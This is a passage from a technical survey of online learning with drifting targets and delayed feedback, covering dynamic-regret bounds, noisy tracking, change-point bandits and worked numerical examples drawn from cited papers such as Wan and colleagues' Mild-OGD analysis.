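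If the learner expects to play B at least 25 times in an interval, it loses at least 12.5. If it expects to play B less often, then in some block it expects to play B fewer than 0.5 times. The adversary lowers B's loss to 0 for that block. With probability at least one half, the learner misses the change and loses 25. Either way, the expected loss is at least 12.5 per interval, or 50 in total, and the adversary makes at most eight changes. In general, the unavoidable regret is of order √(ΓT).

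With full information and no noise, the learner would see each change right after it happened, and regret would be of order Γ.

For K arms, the minimax rate is of order √(K(Γ + 1)T), where Γ + 1 is the number of stretches without a change. The Exp3.S algorithm keeps some weight on every arm so that it can recover when the best one changes, and it comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate. According to *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019), it must know both T and the number of changes to get that close. *A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2019) gave a lower bound that depends on both the number of arms and the number of changes, which confirmed that Exp3.S is close to optimal.

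The average regret per round thus depends on how often the best arm changes. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) gives an explicit bound in terms of this frequency for problems where each action's expected reward is linear in its features. With two arms, rewards between −1 and 1, and one change per 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.09 per round.

### Squared tracking error under noise

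Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, analysed how well a learner with a constant step size can follow a target under noise. In the simplest case, the learner sees the target θₜ plus noise and moves a fraction η of the way from its current estimate xₜ to that observation. In the general case, it sees the noisy output of a linear rule that brings any estimate closer to the target by at least a fraction κ of the remaining distance. Some methods in reinforcement learning update their estimates of future reward in this way. The total expected squared error satisfies

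Σ E‖xₜ − θₜ‖² ≤ ‖x₁ − θ₁‖²/(ηκ) + ητσ²T/(κ(2 − ηκ)) + S/(η²κ²)

The three terms are the costs of a bad starting point, noise and lag. The factor τ equals 1 if the errors in different rounds are independent, and is larger if they persist. With an exact starting point and the best step size, provided that this is at most 1, the bound becomes

Total squared error < 2(τσ²T)^(2/3) S^(1/3)/κ^(4/3)

For direct observations with independent noise, σ = 1 and a steady drift of 0.001, the best step size is about 0.0126. The learner then effectively averages over roughly the last 79 rounds, close to the window of 100 derived above. Its mean squared error is below 0.02, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.14.

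When noise is persistent, the learner needs a longer memory. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation decays geometrically with the lag between errors, τ is 9. The best step size falls by about half, and the bound on the squared error rises by a factor of 4.3.

Khodadadian proved matching lower bounds for a one-dimensional target with Gaussian noise, over a wide range of S. They apply even to an estimator that waits until the end and uses all the observations, so later observations cannot improve the rate. The constants are still far apart. For independent noise, the factor is 1/4,096 in the lower bound and 2 in the upper bound.

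The bound also overstates the error caused by an isolated jump. For the threshold that moves from 0.2 to 0.8 in 10,000 rounds, with σ = 1, it gives a total squared error of 78 if the movement is gradual and 660 if it is a single jump. But the lag after a single jump of 0.6 shrinks geometrically, and its squares add up to about 0.18/η. Noise adds about 5,000η, so the total is about 60 when η = 0.006. The bound is much larger because it must hold for every sequence with the same squared movement, including those that keep moving throughout the game.

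### The fastest drift a learner can follow

Learning theorists had earlier asked the question in reverse: how slowly must a target move if the learner is to keep its error below some level ε? In their model, the learner classifies random cases, and the correct rule changes a little in each round. The drift rate v is the largest fraction of cases on which the rules of two successive rounds may disagree. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, trace the problem to David Helmbold and Philip Long. The best general result they report, which Long proved in 1999, is that a learner can tolerate a drift rate of order

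v = ε²/h

where h is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated the possible rules are. In 1994 Helmbold and Long had already proved a result within a logarithmic factor of this, along with a lower bound. If the rules consist of h intervals and the drift rate is at least about 55ε²/h, no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε in any round, at least for small ε.

The exponent again comes from the choice of window length w. In this model the labels are always correct, so the error from limited data falls like h/w instead of √(h/w). Adding the error from drift, vw, gives a total of h/w + vw, which is smallest at w = √(h/v), where it equals 2√(hv). Keeping this total to at most ε requires v ≤ ε²/(4h).

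If no available rule fits the data perfectly, the slower rate √(h/w) applies and the tolerable drift falls to order ε³/h. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace the work behind this result from Helmbold and Long, through Bartlett's 1992 model of a changing distribution, to Long's tight bound in 1998. With ε = 0.05, h = 10 and constants left out, the correct rule may change on one case in 4,000 per round if the labels are perfect. In the harder setting, the distribution may change by only one part in 80,000 per round. Halving the permitted error cuts the tolerable drift to a quarter in the easier setting and an eighth in the harder one.

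These limits don't account for computing time. Helmbold and Long also gave a method that runs efficiently for some common classes of rules, but the drift it tolerates is smaller by a factor of h log(1/ε), or about 30 in this example.

The same trade-off appears when estimating a whole distribution, such as the shares of k products in a shop's sales. In Mazzetto (2024), *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, the best window is of order (k/v²)^(1/3) and the error is of order (kv)^(1/3), which are the window formulas above with √k in place of σ. With ten products and a drift of 0.001 per round, the window is about 215 sales.

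### When the drift rate is unknown

All these choices of window or step size require knowing the drift rate, and a wrong guess can make the regret bound much larger. Besbes and colleagues consider a learner that assumes the loss variation V is constant when it grows like T^(1/4). For strongly convex losses with noisy loss values, the learner's regret bound is of order T^(11/12), compared with T^(3/4) under the right tuning. At T = 10,000, these powers are about 4,600 and 1,000.

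One remedy is to run several learners at once. Ader, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, runs copies of gradient descent whose step sizes double from one copy to the next. It plays a weighted average of their actions and moves weight towards the copies with lower losses. For 10,000 rounds it needs eight copies. With a path length of 10, its bound for the inspector is about 840, compared with 485 for a single learner that knows the path length. An improved version uses one gradient per round for all the copies.

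Khodadadian's adaptive method works in a similar way, using 15 trackers for 10,000 rounds. It needs an extra, unbiased observation of the target in every round to score the trackers. When the target is a single number observed directly, earlier forecasting methods achieve nearly the same rate without the extra observations.

Mazzetto and Upfal adapt the window size to the data. Their algorithm starts with the latest observation and keeps doubling the window as long as the estimates from the latest r and the latest 2r observations differ by no more than sampling noise could explain. It never estimates the drift, which would be impossible in general with one observation per round. It can do without that estimate because drift too small to show up in the comparison adds little error to the longer window's estimate.

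In the example with σ = 1 and v = 0.001, drift makes the two averages differ by about vr/2, while the standard error of the shorter-window average is 1/√r. If the algorithm stops when the difference exceeds four standard errors, and chance fluctuations are small, it settles on a window of 512. The error is then about 0.30, twice the minimum. Similarly, Mazzetto and Upfal guarantee an error within a constant factor of the best achievable bound, apart from a very small logarithmic term. Without drift, the window keeps growing until it covers nearly all the data, or at least a fixed share of it.

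Noise with occasional extreme values makes adaptation harder. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives a learner that achieves the minimax rate without knowing the size of the gradients or the noise, provided it knows an upper bound on the path length. Whether a worse rate is unavoidable without that bound remains open.

In bandit problems, guarding against change increases regret even when no change occurs. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* cites a result by Aurélien Garivier and Eric Moulines that an algorithm with regret R on an unchanging problem has regret of at least order T/R on some problem with at most two changes. An algorithm with regret of order log T when nothing changes can therefore have regret of order T/log T when something does. To guarantee regret of order √T on the changing problems, an algorithm must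 also have regret of order √T on the unchanging one.

*Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021) gives an algorithm that adapts optimally to the number of changes in the best arm without knowing that number in advance. Its regret can be even lower because it depends only on significant shifts, which may be much rarer than changes in the best arm. The paper left open whether a learner can adapt in the same way when the comparator is an arbitrary sequence of arms.

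## How delay and drift combine in the worst case

Delay multiplies worst-case regret against a fixed action by about √(d + 1). With immediate feedback, drift multiplies it by about √(1 + P/D). Wan and colleagues proved in 2024 that when both are present, regret grows by the product of the two factors. With full information, the smallest dynamic regret that any algorithm can guarantee is of order

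G√((d + 1)T(D² + DP))

until the delay becomes so long that the reports are useless.

The delay and drift factors multiply because the best step size is smaller under delay and larger under drift. For an inspector with T = 10,000, immediate reports and a fixed comparator, the best step size is 0.01. A delay of 49 rounds alone lowers it to about 0.001, and a path length of 10 alone raises it to about 0.048. With both, the best step size is about 0.0047, which is a poor fit for either problem alone.

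### One step for each late report

The learner of Quanrud and Khashabi adds up all the gradients that arrive in a round and takes one step. Wan and colleagues' learner takes a separate step for each gradient. In every round it does the following:

1. It plays its current action.
2. At the end of the round, it sorts the gradients that have just arrived by the round they concern, oldest first.
3. It takes one ordinary gradient step of size η for each gradient in turn.

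To state the bound, number the gradients in the order in which the learner uses them. Let uₜ be the comparator in round t, as before, and let u′ₜ be the comparator in the round that the tth gradient concerns. Then

Dynamic regret ≤ (D² + DP)/η + ηG²(T + total delay) + G × Σ‖uₜ − u′ₜ‖

The term (D² + DP)/η accounts for the regret from a bad starting point and from following the comparator with steps of limited size. The term with the total delay accounts for the regret from overreacting to individual gradients and from applying them late. The final sum, which Wan and colleagues call the comparator drift, had not appeared in earlier work on delay or dynamic regret.

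The proof reduces the delayed game to one without delay by making two substitutions. The first replaces the old action, where a late gradient was evaluated, with the learner's current action. As with a fixed comparator, this adds at most ηG² times the total delay to the total regret. The second replaces the old comparator u′ₜ with uₜ, which changes the regret by at most G‖uₜ − u′ₜ‖ for each gradient. The standard analysis of gradient descent without delay, applied to the comparators u₁, u₂, … in order, gives the rest of the bound.

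If reports arrive in round order, u′ₜ equals uₜ and the comparator drift is zero, even though the target moves while the learner waits. A constant delay always preserves this order. The target's movement still causes regret because the delay forces the learner to use a small η, which makes DP/η large.

Reports that arrive out of order make the comparator drift positive. Suppose the report for day 1 takes 100 days and every other report is immediate. The learner uses the report for day 2 first, the report for day 3 second, and so on. Ninety-nine gradients are one place early, and the gradient for day 1 is 99 places late. If the comparator moves by 0.001 per day in one direction, the comparator drift is 99 × 0.001 from the early gradients plus 0.099 from the late one, or about 0.2.

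When delays vary, let d be the longest one. No gradient can be more than d places out of position, and Wan and colleagues used this to show that the comparator drift is at most 2(d + 1)P. The drift is also at most D times the number of gradients that are out of position, which is at most T. The smaller of two bounds is never more than the square root of their product, so the comparator drift is at most √(2(d + 1)TDP). So in the worst case, receiving gradients out of order does not raise the order of the bound above what it would be if every report took the longest delay.

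If the reports do arrive in order, the bound depends on the average delay instead of the longest one. In the earlier example of a laboratory that closes for 100 days, suppose the comparator has a path length of 10. With the best step size, the bound is 811, compared with 663 if the laboratory never closes. A bound based on the longest delay would be 6,633.

### Many step sizes at once

The best step size is √(D(D + P)) divided by G√(T + total delay), and it gives

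Dynamic regret ≤ 2G√(D(D + P)(T + total delay))

when reports arrive in order. The learner does not know P, however. If it chooses the step size as though P were zero, its bound becomes (2D + P)G√(T + total delay), which grows in proportion to P instead of its square root.

Wan and colleagues' improved algorithm, Mild-OGD, solves this problem as Ader does, by running copies of the learner with different step sizes and weighting their actions. With delays, evidence about which copy is doing well also arrives late. When feedback on an old round arrives, Mild-OGD estimates the loss of each copy's proposal from that round and shifts weight towards the copies with lower losses.

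The loss estimate is a linear approximation based on the gradient at the action Mild-OGD played, so a single gradient is enough to score and update every copy. If each copy were updated with the gradient at its own action, the algorithm would need a separate gradient for every copy in every round, and these might arrive at different times.

With in-order reports, the guarantee is

Dynamic regret ≤ [3√(D(D + P)) + D + 2D ln(k + 1)] × G√(T + total delay)

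where k is the position of the most suitable step size in the list. The logarithm grows very slowly, so the order of the bound is √((d + 1)T(P + 1)) when D and G are 1 and every report is d rounds late. If reports can arrive out of order, the bound increases by 2(d + 1)GP or GDT, whichever is smaller.

This guarantee holds for every comparator sequence at once. Sequences that follow the losses more closely have a lower total loss but a longer path. Mild-OGD's total loss is bounded by the best compromise between comparator loss and path length, and nobody has to choose the sequence in advance.

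The algorithm also does not need to know the total delay in advance. It keeps a running count of outstanding reports, and when the accumulated count exceeds its current estimate of the total delay, it doubles the estimate and restarts with smaller steps. However, each restart discards everything the copies have learned. The reports must also carry labels so that Mild-OGD can look up old proposals. The single learner needs no labels if the reports arrive in order.

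According to Wan and colleagues, earlier work on allocating network resources had reached the same rate for a fixed, known delay, but only when the comparators were the minimizers of each round's loss and the learner knew their path length.

### Why the rate cannot be improved

The matching lower bound extends the coin-toss argument for a fixed comparator. For the inspector, the adversary sets up the game as follows:

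1. It divides the game into long stretches of about TD/P rounds. A comparator that stays still within each stretch, and moves by at most D between stretches, has a path length of at most P.
2. It divides each stretch into blocks of d + 1 rounds. Before each block it tosses a fair coin and sets the target for the whole block to 0 or 1.
3. It withholds every report on a block until the end of that block.

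As before, the learner's expected loss is 1/2 per round, and the comparator takes the side that came up more often in each stretch. Each stretch contains about TD/((d + 1)P) tosses, a number that shrinks as the delay or the drift increases. With fewer tosses, the leading side's expected lead is a larger fraction of the tosses, so the comparator gains more per round.

In several dimensions, Wan and colleagues use a cube of allowed actions and linear losses with a random sign for each coordinate. A standard result, Khintchine's inequality, then gives a lower limit on how far a sum of random signs lies from zero on average. Let L be TD divided by the larger of P and D, rounded up. For every algorithm, some sequence of losses, comparators and delays gives

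- dynamic regret ≥ GDT/(2√2), or about 0.35GDT, if d + 1 > L
- dynamic regret ≥ G√((d + 1)D × max(P, D) × T)/(4√2) otherwise

The comparators in this sequence have a path length of at most P, and no delay is longer than d. The adversary varies the delay across rounds so that all the reports on a block arrive together. A constant delay of d would be at least as hard for the learner, since no report would arrive earlier. Showing the learner the whole loss function would not help, because the learner would still see nothing about the block until the block was over.

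### The crossing time

When the path length P is at least D, the threshold L is about TD/P. Since P/T is the drift rate v, this equals D/v, the number of rounds the target would need to cross the whole action set at its average speed. If the target travels a distance of 10 over 10,000 rounds and the set has diameter 1, the crossing time is 1,000 rounds.

For the inspector, the reports lose all their value in the worst case once d + 1 reaches the crossing time. Each stretch then contains a single toss, and the learner sees the result only after the stretch ends. The comparator matches the target in every round, and any learner's expected regret is 0.5 per round. An inspector who stays at 0.5 and ignores the reports guarantees the same figure, so no algorithm can guarantee less regret. The general theorem has the smaller constant 0.35 because Khintchine's inequality must cover any number of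 tosses.

Regret can be linear in T well before this point. If the target keeps drifting at a steady rate, then P = vT and the square-root branch of the lower bound becomes

GT√((d + 1)Dv)/(4√2)

which is also proportional to T. The average regret per round therefore stays above a fixed level at any delay, including zero. This level depends on (d + 1)v, the average distance that the target travels between the round a report describes and the first round in which the learner can use it. A later section uses this relationship to work out how short the delay must be. For regret to be sublinear at a fixed delay, the path length has to grow more slowly than the horizon.

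### A worked example

Take D = G = 1, T = 10,000 and P = 10, and let every report be 49 rounds late, which is d = 50 in Wan and colleagues' count. The lower bound is

√(50 × 10 × 10,000)/(4√2) ≈ 395

and Mild-OGD's upper bound is 9,296. The greatest possible loss is 10,000. In theory the algorithm is optimal, but the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 23, and the upper one is only 7 per cent below the loss of an inspector who is as wrong as possible every day. It is also well above the 5,000 that the inspector can guarantee by ignoring the reports.

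Some of the gap comes from looseness in the lower bound. A final simplification in the proof lowers the bound from 791 to 395, and calculating the average lead in the coin tosses exactly gives 881. Each of the ten stretches has 20 tosses, and the winning side takes about 11.8 of them on average, so the comparator gains about 1.76 blocks of 50 rounds per stretch.

The upper bound is high mainly because Mild-OGD is not given the path length. A single learner that is given it has a bound of 4,690. Even a single learner with its step size set for a fixed comparator has a lower bound than Mild-OGD, at 8,485. Running several step sizes lowers the bound only when the path is longer. With the same delay, a million rounds and a path length of 100, the bound per round is 0.24 for Mild-OGD and 0.72 for the learner set for a fixed comparator.

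For a constant delay, the old method of rotating d + 1 learners gives a better guarantee still. Joulani and colleagues analysed it only for static regret, but the extension is short. Each of the 50 learners faces every fiftieth comparator, and skipping comparators cannot lengthen the path. Zinkevich's bound therefore applies to each learner with T/50 rounds and a path length of at most P. If the path length is known, the sum is

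Dynamic regret ≤ G√((d + 1)T(3.5D² + 2DP))

or 3,428 in the example. The smallest regret that an inspector who knows the path length can guarantee is therefore between 881 and 3,428, or between about 0.09 and 0.34 per round.

The table repeats the calculation for other delays. The last column gives the better of two guarantees, one for rotation with a known path length and one for staying at 0.5.

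| Delay d | Theorem's lower bound | Exact coin-toss regret | Best of the two guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 126 | 485 |
| 9 | 177 | 398 | 1,533 |
| 49 | 395 | 881 | 3,428 |
| 99 | 559 | 1,230 | 4,848 |
| 199 | 791 | 1,875 | 5,000 (stay at 0.5) |
| 999 | 1,768 | 5,000 | 5,000 (stay at 0.5) |

Rotation is better than staying at 0.5 only when the delay is below about 105, roughly a tenth of the crossing time. For delays between that point and 999, these bounds don't determine how much a learner can gain from the reports.

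Most of the regret in the coin-toss game comes from noise. The target jumps between 0 and 1 about 100 times, whereas the comparator moves at most nine times. If the target had a path length of 10 and the reports were exact, the inspector could copy the latest report. The loss after the first report would then be at most (d + 1)P, or 500, and the loss before it at most 25. The expression (d + 1)P grows in proportion to both delay and drift, but it starts much lower than the square-root rate. The two are equal at the crossing time, when both reach TD.

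### Late reports in any order

Wan and colleagues left open whether the total delay could replace the longest delay when reports arrive out of order. Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret*, showed that it can, even when the set of actions is unbounded. The unbounded case matters, for example, to an investor who can borrow and sell short, because there may be no natural limit on the size of a position.

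Their proof matches each gradient with the comparator in the round when the gradient arrives, whatever its place in the order. Let hₜ be the sum of the gradients that arrive at the end of round t, mₜ the number outstanding at the start of the round, and σ the largest value of mₜ. Then

Dynamic regret ≤ Σ⟨hₜ, xₜ − uₜ⟩ + G × Σmₜ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ + GPσ

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is ordinary multiplication in one dimension. The term GPσ appears because each movement of the comparator affects the matching of at most σ outstanding gradients. The sum in the middle is a penalty for moving, like the one in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, but here it applies to a moving comparator.

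The penalty increases with the number of outstanding reports, so it is best to update when few are outstanding. The algorithm collects gradients without changing its action until the size of their sum exceeds G times the number outstanding, then makes one update for the whole batch. Because the path length is unknown, it runs many copies with different step sizes in parallel and plays the sum of their actions.

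Let M be the comparator's greatest distance from the starting point. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantee is

Dynamic regret ≤ G(M + P)(1 + σ) + G√((M² + MP)(T + total delay))

The algorithm does not need to know M or P. Under a constant delay, the square-root term is larger when the delay is below roughly the crossing time, with M in place of D.

The improvement is greatest when a few reports are very late. Suppose that one report in every hundred takes 1,000 rounds to arrive, the rest arrive immediately, and M = 1, P = 10 and T = 10,000. About ten reports are then outstanding at a time, and the total delay is 94,500. Without constants and logarithms, the square-root term is about 1,070 and the other term is about 120. The allowance for out-of-order reports in Wan and colleagues' guarantee is 10,000 alone.

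### Forecasting the missing reports

The lower bound depends on coin tosses that nobody can predict. If the learner can forecast the gradients it is still waiting for, it may do much better. Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence*, give an algorithm that uses such forecasts in place of the missing gradients and replaces them with the true values as reports arrive. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its regret is of order

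(d + 1)^(3/2) × √(1 + P) × √(sum of squared forecast errors)

If the forecasts are perfect, regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts and however far the target moves. If they are poor, the guarantee is worse than Mild-OGD's, because delay enters the bound with the power 3/2 instead of 1/2. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only if the typical forecast error is below G/(d + 1). At a delay of 49 rounds, that is 2 per cent of G, the steepest possible slope. The learner may also have to forecast its own next action, since the gradient generally depends on that action.

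### Guarantees for every stretch of time

A bound on total regret limits the average regret per round but allows the losses to be concentrated in one part of the game. In the worked example, the guarantee of 3,428 over 10,000 days averages 0.34 per day, but it also allows an inspector to be wrong by 1 every day for more than nine years and right on all the other days. The average is the wrong quantity to limit if a long run of errors does more harm than the same errors spread out.

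*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) introduced algorithms that perform close to optimally on every interval of consecutive rounds. Their regret guarantee has to shrink with the interval. As Orabona points out, a single limit on regret for intervals of all lengths would be at least of order √T in the worst case. For T = 10,000 that is about 100, which is no use for an interval of 100 rounds or fewer, because the inspector could not lose more than 100 there anyway.

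Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs*, proved an interval guarantee that covers delay and drift together. For any interval I with n rounds, let P(I) be the comparator's path length within it. Count the delays of reports on rounds in I, cutting each one off at the end of the interval. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a smaller term, regret on the interval is at most

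G√((D² + D × P(I)) × (n + total delay within I))

They note that an earlier result in *Black-Box Reductions for Decentralized Online Convex Optimization in Changing Environments* (Wan, 2025), by contrast, compared the learner only with a fixed action on each interval and depended on the longest delay in the whole game. The new bound also works for bounded sets of actions and does not require reports to arrive in order.

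The algorithm runs a separate learner on each of many periods, whose lengths are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each learner is active only during its own period, and about 14 are active at once after 10,000 rounds. Any interval can be split into a fairly small number of these periods. A learner that has just started is not influenced by outdated data, so the algorithm can shift weight to it after a sudden change.

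With delayed feedback, shifting weight in this way adds a penalty to the regret bound. Changing the learners' weights moves the action that the algorithm plays, even if none of the learners moves, and movement is penalized while reports are outstanding. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore designed a weighting rule that accounts for this penalty. They also changed how the algorithm collects gradients into batches. It waits until the gradients' individual sizes add up to a large enough total, whereas Qiu and colleagues add the gradients first and then measure the size of the result. The total of the individual sizes never falls as more gradients arrive, which lets the proof handle intervals that begin or end in the middle of a batch.

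With a delay of 49 rounds, D = G = 1 and the omitted factors and terms left out, the formula gives these values:

| Interval | Regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rounds, comparator still | 499 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 rounds, comparator crosses the range once | 312 | 0.31 |
| 100 rounds, comparator still | 61 | 0.61 |

The interval bound for the quiet 5,000 rounds does not depend on how far the target moves in the rest of the game. A whole-game bound limits regret in the quiet period only by limiting the total, and movement anywhere in the game raises that limit. The interval guarantee therefore shows that the learner recovers after a turbulent period. Over 100 rounds, however, the formula gives more than the 0.5 per round that the inspector can guarantee by staying put. An interval only twice as long as the delay is too short for many reports on it to arrive in time.

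The smaller term left out of the formula is of order G(D + P(I)) times the sum of σ and the longest delay before the interval begins. It accounts for reports from earlier rounds that arrive during the interval and influence the learner. In the example, it adds roughly 100 to the regret for a quiet interval, which is minor over 5,000 rounds but larger than the main term over 100 rounds. Jacobsen and colleagues left open whether a guarantee could avoid depending on delays from before the interval.

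## How delay and drift combine when outcomes are random

When outcomes are independent random draws, delay adds only a fixed amount to the regret against a fixed action, instead of multiplying it as in the worst case. If the distribution also changes abruptly, everything the learner knows can become useless, so the learner has to wait for new reports after every change. Under steady drift, old reports become only slightly less accurate each round.

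### Abrupt changes

Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, studied a bandit problem in which the expected rewards of K arms change abruptly Γ times. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and arrive d rounds late. Regret is dynamic, so the comparator plays the arm with the highest expected reward in every round. Their Proposition 1 says that any algorithm that learns only from the late rewards has, on some problem of this kind, a regret of at least order

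min{T, √(K(Γ + 1)T) + (Γ + 1)d}

We can derive the formula by dividing the game into Γ + 1 equal stretches of l = T/(Γ + 1) rounds and choosing the arms' reward distributions independently for each stretch. Even if the learner is told when each stretch begins, which can only help it, rewards from earlier stretches give it no information about the current one, so it has to start again. Each stretch is then an ordinary bandit problem with delay, where the unavoidable regret is of order √(Kl) + d. Adding up the regret over all the stretches gives the formula.

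The two parts of √(Kl) + d come from different problems. Regret of order √(Kl) is unavoidable when the arms are nearly equal and the learner needs many noisy rewards to tell them apart. Regret of order d is unavoidable when one arm is much better than the rest and the learner has to guess which one until the first reward arrives. The larger part is at least half the sum, so the worst-case regret is at least of order √(Kl) + d even if no single problem causes both.

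The regret from guessing is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose one of four arms always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0, and a random draw picks the good arm at the start of each stretch. The first reward from a stretch arrives at the end of its round d + 1, so the learner makes its first d + 1 choices without feedback from that stretch, and each is wrong with probability 3/4. The table compares this example with the formula, without its constants, for K = 4, T = 8,000 and Γ = 3, which Vernade and colleagues also used in simulations.

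| Delay d | √(K(Γ + 1)T) | (Γ + 1)d | Sum | Sum per round | Expected loss from blind guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 358 | 400 | 758 | 0.09 | 303 |
| 500 | 358 | 2,000 | 2,358 | 0.29 | 1,503 |
| 1,000 | 358 | 4,000 | 4,358 | 0.54 | 3,003 |

Dividing the formula by T gives a regret per round of √(K/l) + d/l, where l is 2,000 rounds. The delay term, d/l, is the larger one when d exceeds √(Kl), or about 89 rounds. It reaches its maximum when d equals l, and each stretch then ends before any report on it can affect a choice. Vernade and colleagues describe the same extreme case, in which the environment changes every d rounds and each of the T/d changes adds about d to the regret, for a total of T.

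A longer game does not reduce the regret per round if changes keep coming at the same rate. With a delay of 1,000 rounds and no changes, the formula gives a regret of 0.15 per round over 8,000 rounds and 0.003 over a million. With a change every 2,000 rounds, it gives 0.54 in both cases.

A learner that knows when the changes happen can come close to this lower bound. It can start a new copy of a delayed-bandit algorithm after each change, and with few arms the algorithm of Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues has a regret of about √l + d on each stretch. A learner that does not know when the changes happen has to detect them from delayed rewards. Suppose the success rate of the arm it is playing falls from 0.7 to 0.5. An average of 25 rewards has a standard error of about 0.1, so after about 25 new rewards the fall amounts to two standard errors. With a delay of 100 rounds, the learner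 needs about 125 rounds to detect the fall, because the first reward that reflects it takes 100 rounds to arrive. Detecting an improvement in an arm it rarely plays takes longer.

Vernade and colleagues point to two 2019 algorithms that detect changes without knowing in advance how many there will be. They say it seems straightforward to show that these algorithms match Proposition 1 under delay, up to logarithmic factors, but they do not prove it.

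### How far the target moves during the wait

The inspector whose right threshold can take any value illustrates steady drift. If the threshold never moves by more than v at a time, the newest usable report is off by at most (d + 1)v, or roughly dv when the delay d is long.

Baghi (2026), in *Pooling and Drift in Delayed Bandits*, proved a corresponding bound for squared errors. Let S be the squared movement, as before. If the learner always uses the exact value from d rounds ago, then

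Total squared lag ≤ d²S

The lag in any round is the sum of the last d moves. The square of a sum of d numbers is at most d times the sum of their squares, which gives one factor of d. Each move counts towards the lag in up to d rounds, which gives the second. Baghi states the result for bandit losses, but the proof works for any moving target.

The bound is tight when the target moves at a constant speed v in one direction. With v = 0.001, T = 10,000 and a delay of d = 100, S is 0.01 and the bound is 100, or 0.01 per round. This corresponds to a lag of 0.1, which is exactly dv.

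Other kinds of movement cause much less lag. If a coin toss decides whether each move of 0.001 goes up or down, most of the moves cancel out. The typical lag is then √d × v, or 0.01 in the same example, even though the path length and the squared movement are unchanged. The difference grows with the delay, and at 1,000 rounds the lag is 1 for one-way movement and about 0.03 for random movement. For a single jump of 0.6 and a delay of 100, the lag is 0.6 for 100 rounds, so the squared lags add up to 36, while the bound is 3,600. The harm a delay does therefore depends on whether the target keeps moving in the same direction, as well as on the drift rate.

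### Delay compared with the memory window

The reports in the inspector's problem are noisy as well as late. The following estimate extends the earlier window formula to late reports and does not come from a published paper. If the learner averages w reports and the newest is about d rounds old, their average age is about d + w/2. For a target that moves steadily in one direction,

Error ≈ σ/√w + vw/2 + dv

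Delay adds the same amount for every window, so the best window is still (σ/v)^(2/3) rounds. With that window, the noise term equals vw, and the formula simplifies to

Error ≈ v(1.5w + d)

Delay therefore raises the error by a fraction d/(1.5w). The table shows the result for σ = 1 and v = 0.001, where the best window is 100 rounds. The last two columns give the same calculation for the root mean squared error, with the best window chosen separately for each delay.

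| Delay d | Noise and window lag | Lag from delay | Total | Root mean squared error | Its best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 126 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 120 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 31 |

With a window of 100 rounds, a delay of 10 rounds raises the total error by about 7 per cent. A delay as long as the window raises it by two-thirds, and when the delay is ten times the window, almost all of the error comes from the delay. Short delays add little error because, to reduce the noise, the learner already uses reports that are 50 rounds old on average.

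Delay matters less when outcomes are noisier, because the best window is longer. With σ = 8 and the same drift, the best window is 400 rounds, and a delay of 100 adds only 17 per cent to the error. Faster drift shortens the best window and makes delay matter more. If the target moves eight times as fast and σ is 1, the best window is 25 rounds, and a delay of 100 adds 0.8 to an error of 0.3.

For squared errors, the learner should use a shorter window as the delay grows. A little extra lag adds more squared error when the lag is already large, so shortening the window becomes worth the extra noise.

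These figures assume that the learner only averages past reports. If the target moves at constant speed, the learner can instead fit a straight line to those reports and project it forward. With a delay of 1,000 rounds, a line through the latest 1,000 reports predicts the current target with a typical error of about 0.17, compared with more than 1 for averaging. But the speed has to stay constant for about 2,000 rounds, 1,000 for the reports and 1,000 for the delay. If coin tosses decide the direction of each move, there is no trend to project.

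### Why the worst case gives a square root

When the delay is shorter than the crossing time, the worst-case regret per round is of order G√((d + 1)Dv), which is larger than the G(d + 1)v per round when reports are exact and drift is steady. With D = G = 1 and v = 0.001, the two expressions equal 0.1 and 0.01 if d + 1 = 10, and about 0.32 and 0.1 if d + 1 = 100.

The square root comes from chance, not from how far the comparator moves while the learner waits. In the coin-toss game, each toss lasts d + 1 rounds, and the comparator stays fixed for about D/v rounds at a time. It does better than the learner only because one side usually comes up more often during each of these stretches.

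Over n tosses, one side of the coin leads the other by about √n, which is a fraction 1/√n of the tosses. The comparator stays fixed for D/(v(d + 1)) tosses, so the fraction is √((d + 1)v/D). Multiplying by D and G gives the worst-case rate, G√((d + 1)vD).

Unlike the coin-toss game, the noisy tracking problem has new noise in every round, and its comparator is the true threshold rather than the sequence that fits the noise best in hindsight.

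Noise that persists across rounds can add more error than delay does. Suppose again that σ = 1 and v = 0.001, but that each noise value lasts for 100 rounds. A window of w rounds then contains only w/100 independent values, so the noise in the average rises from 1/√w to 10/√w. The best window grows from 100 to 464 rounds, and the error from noise and window lag rises from 0.15 to 0.70. A delay of 100 rounds still adds only 0.1.

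### Adversarial bandits with a changing best arm

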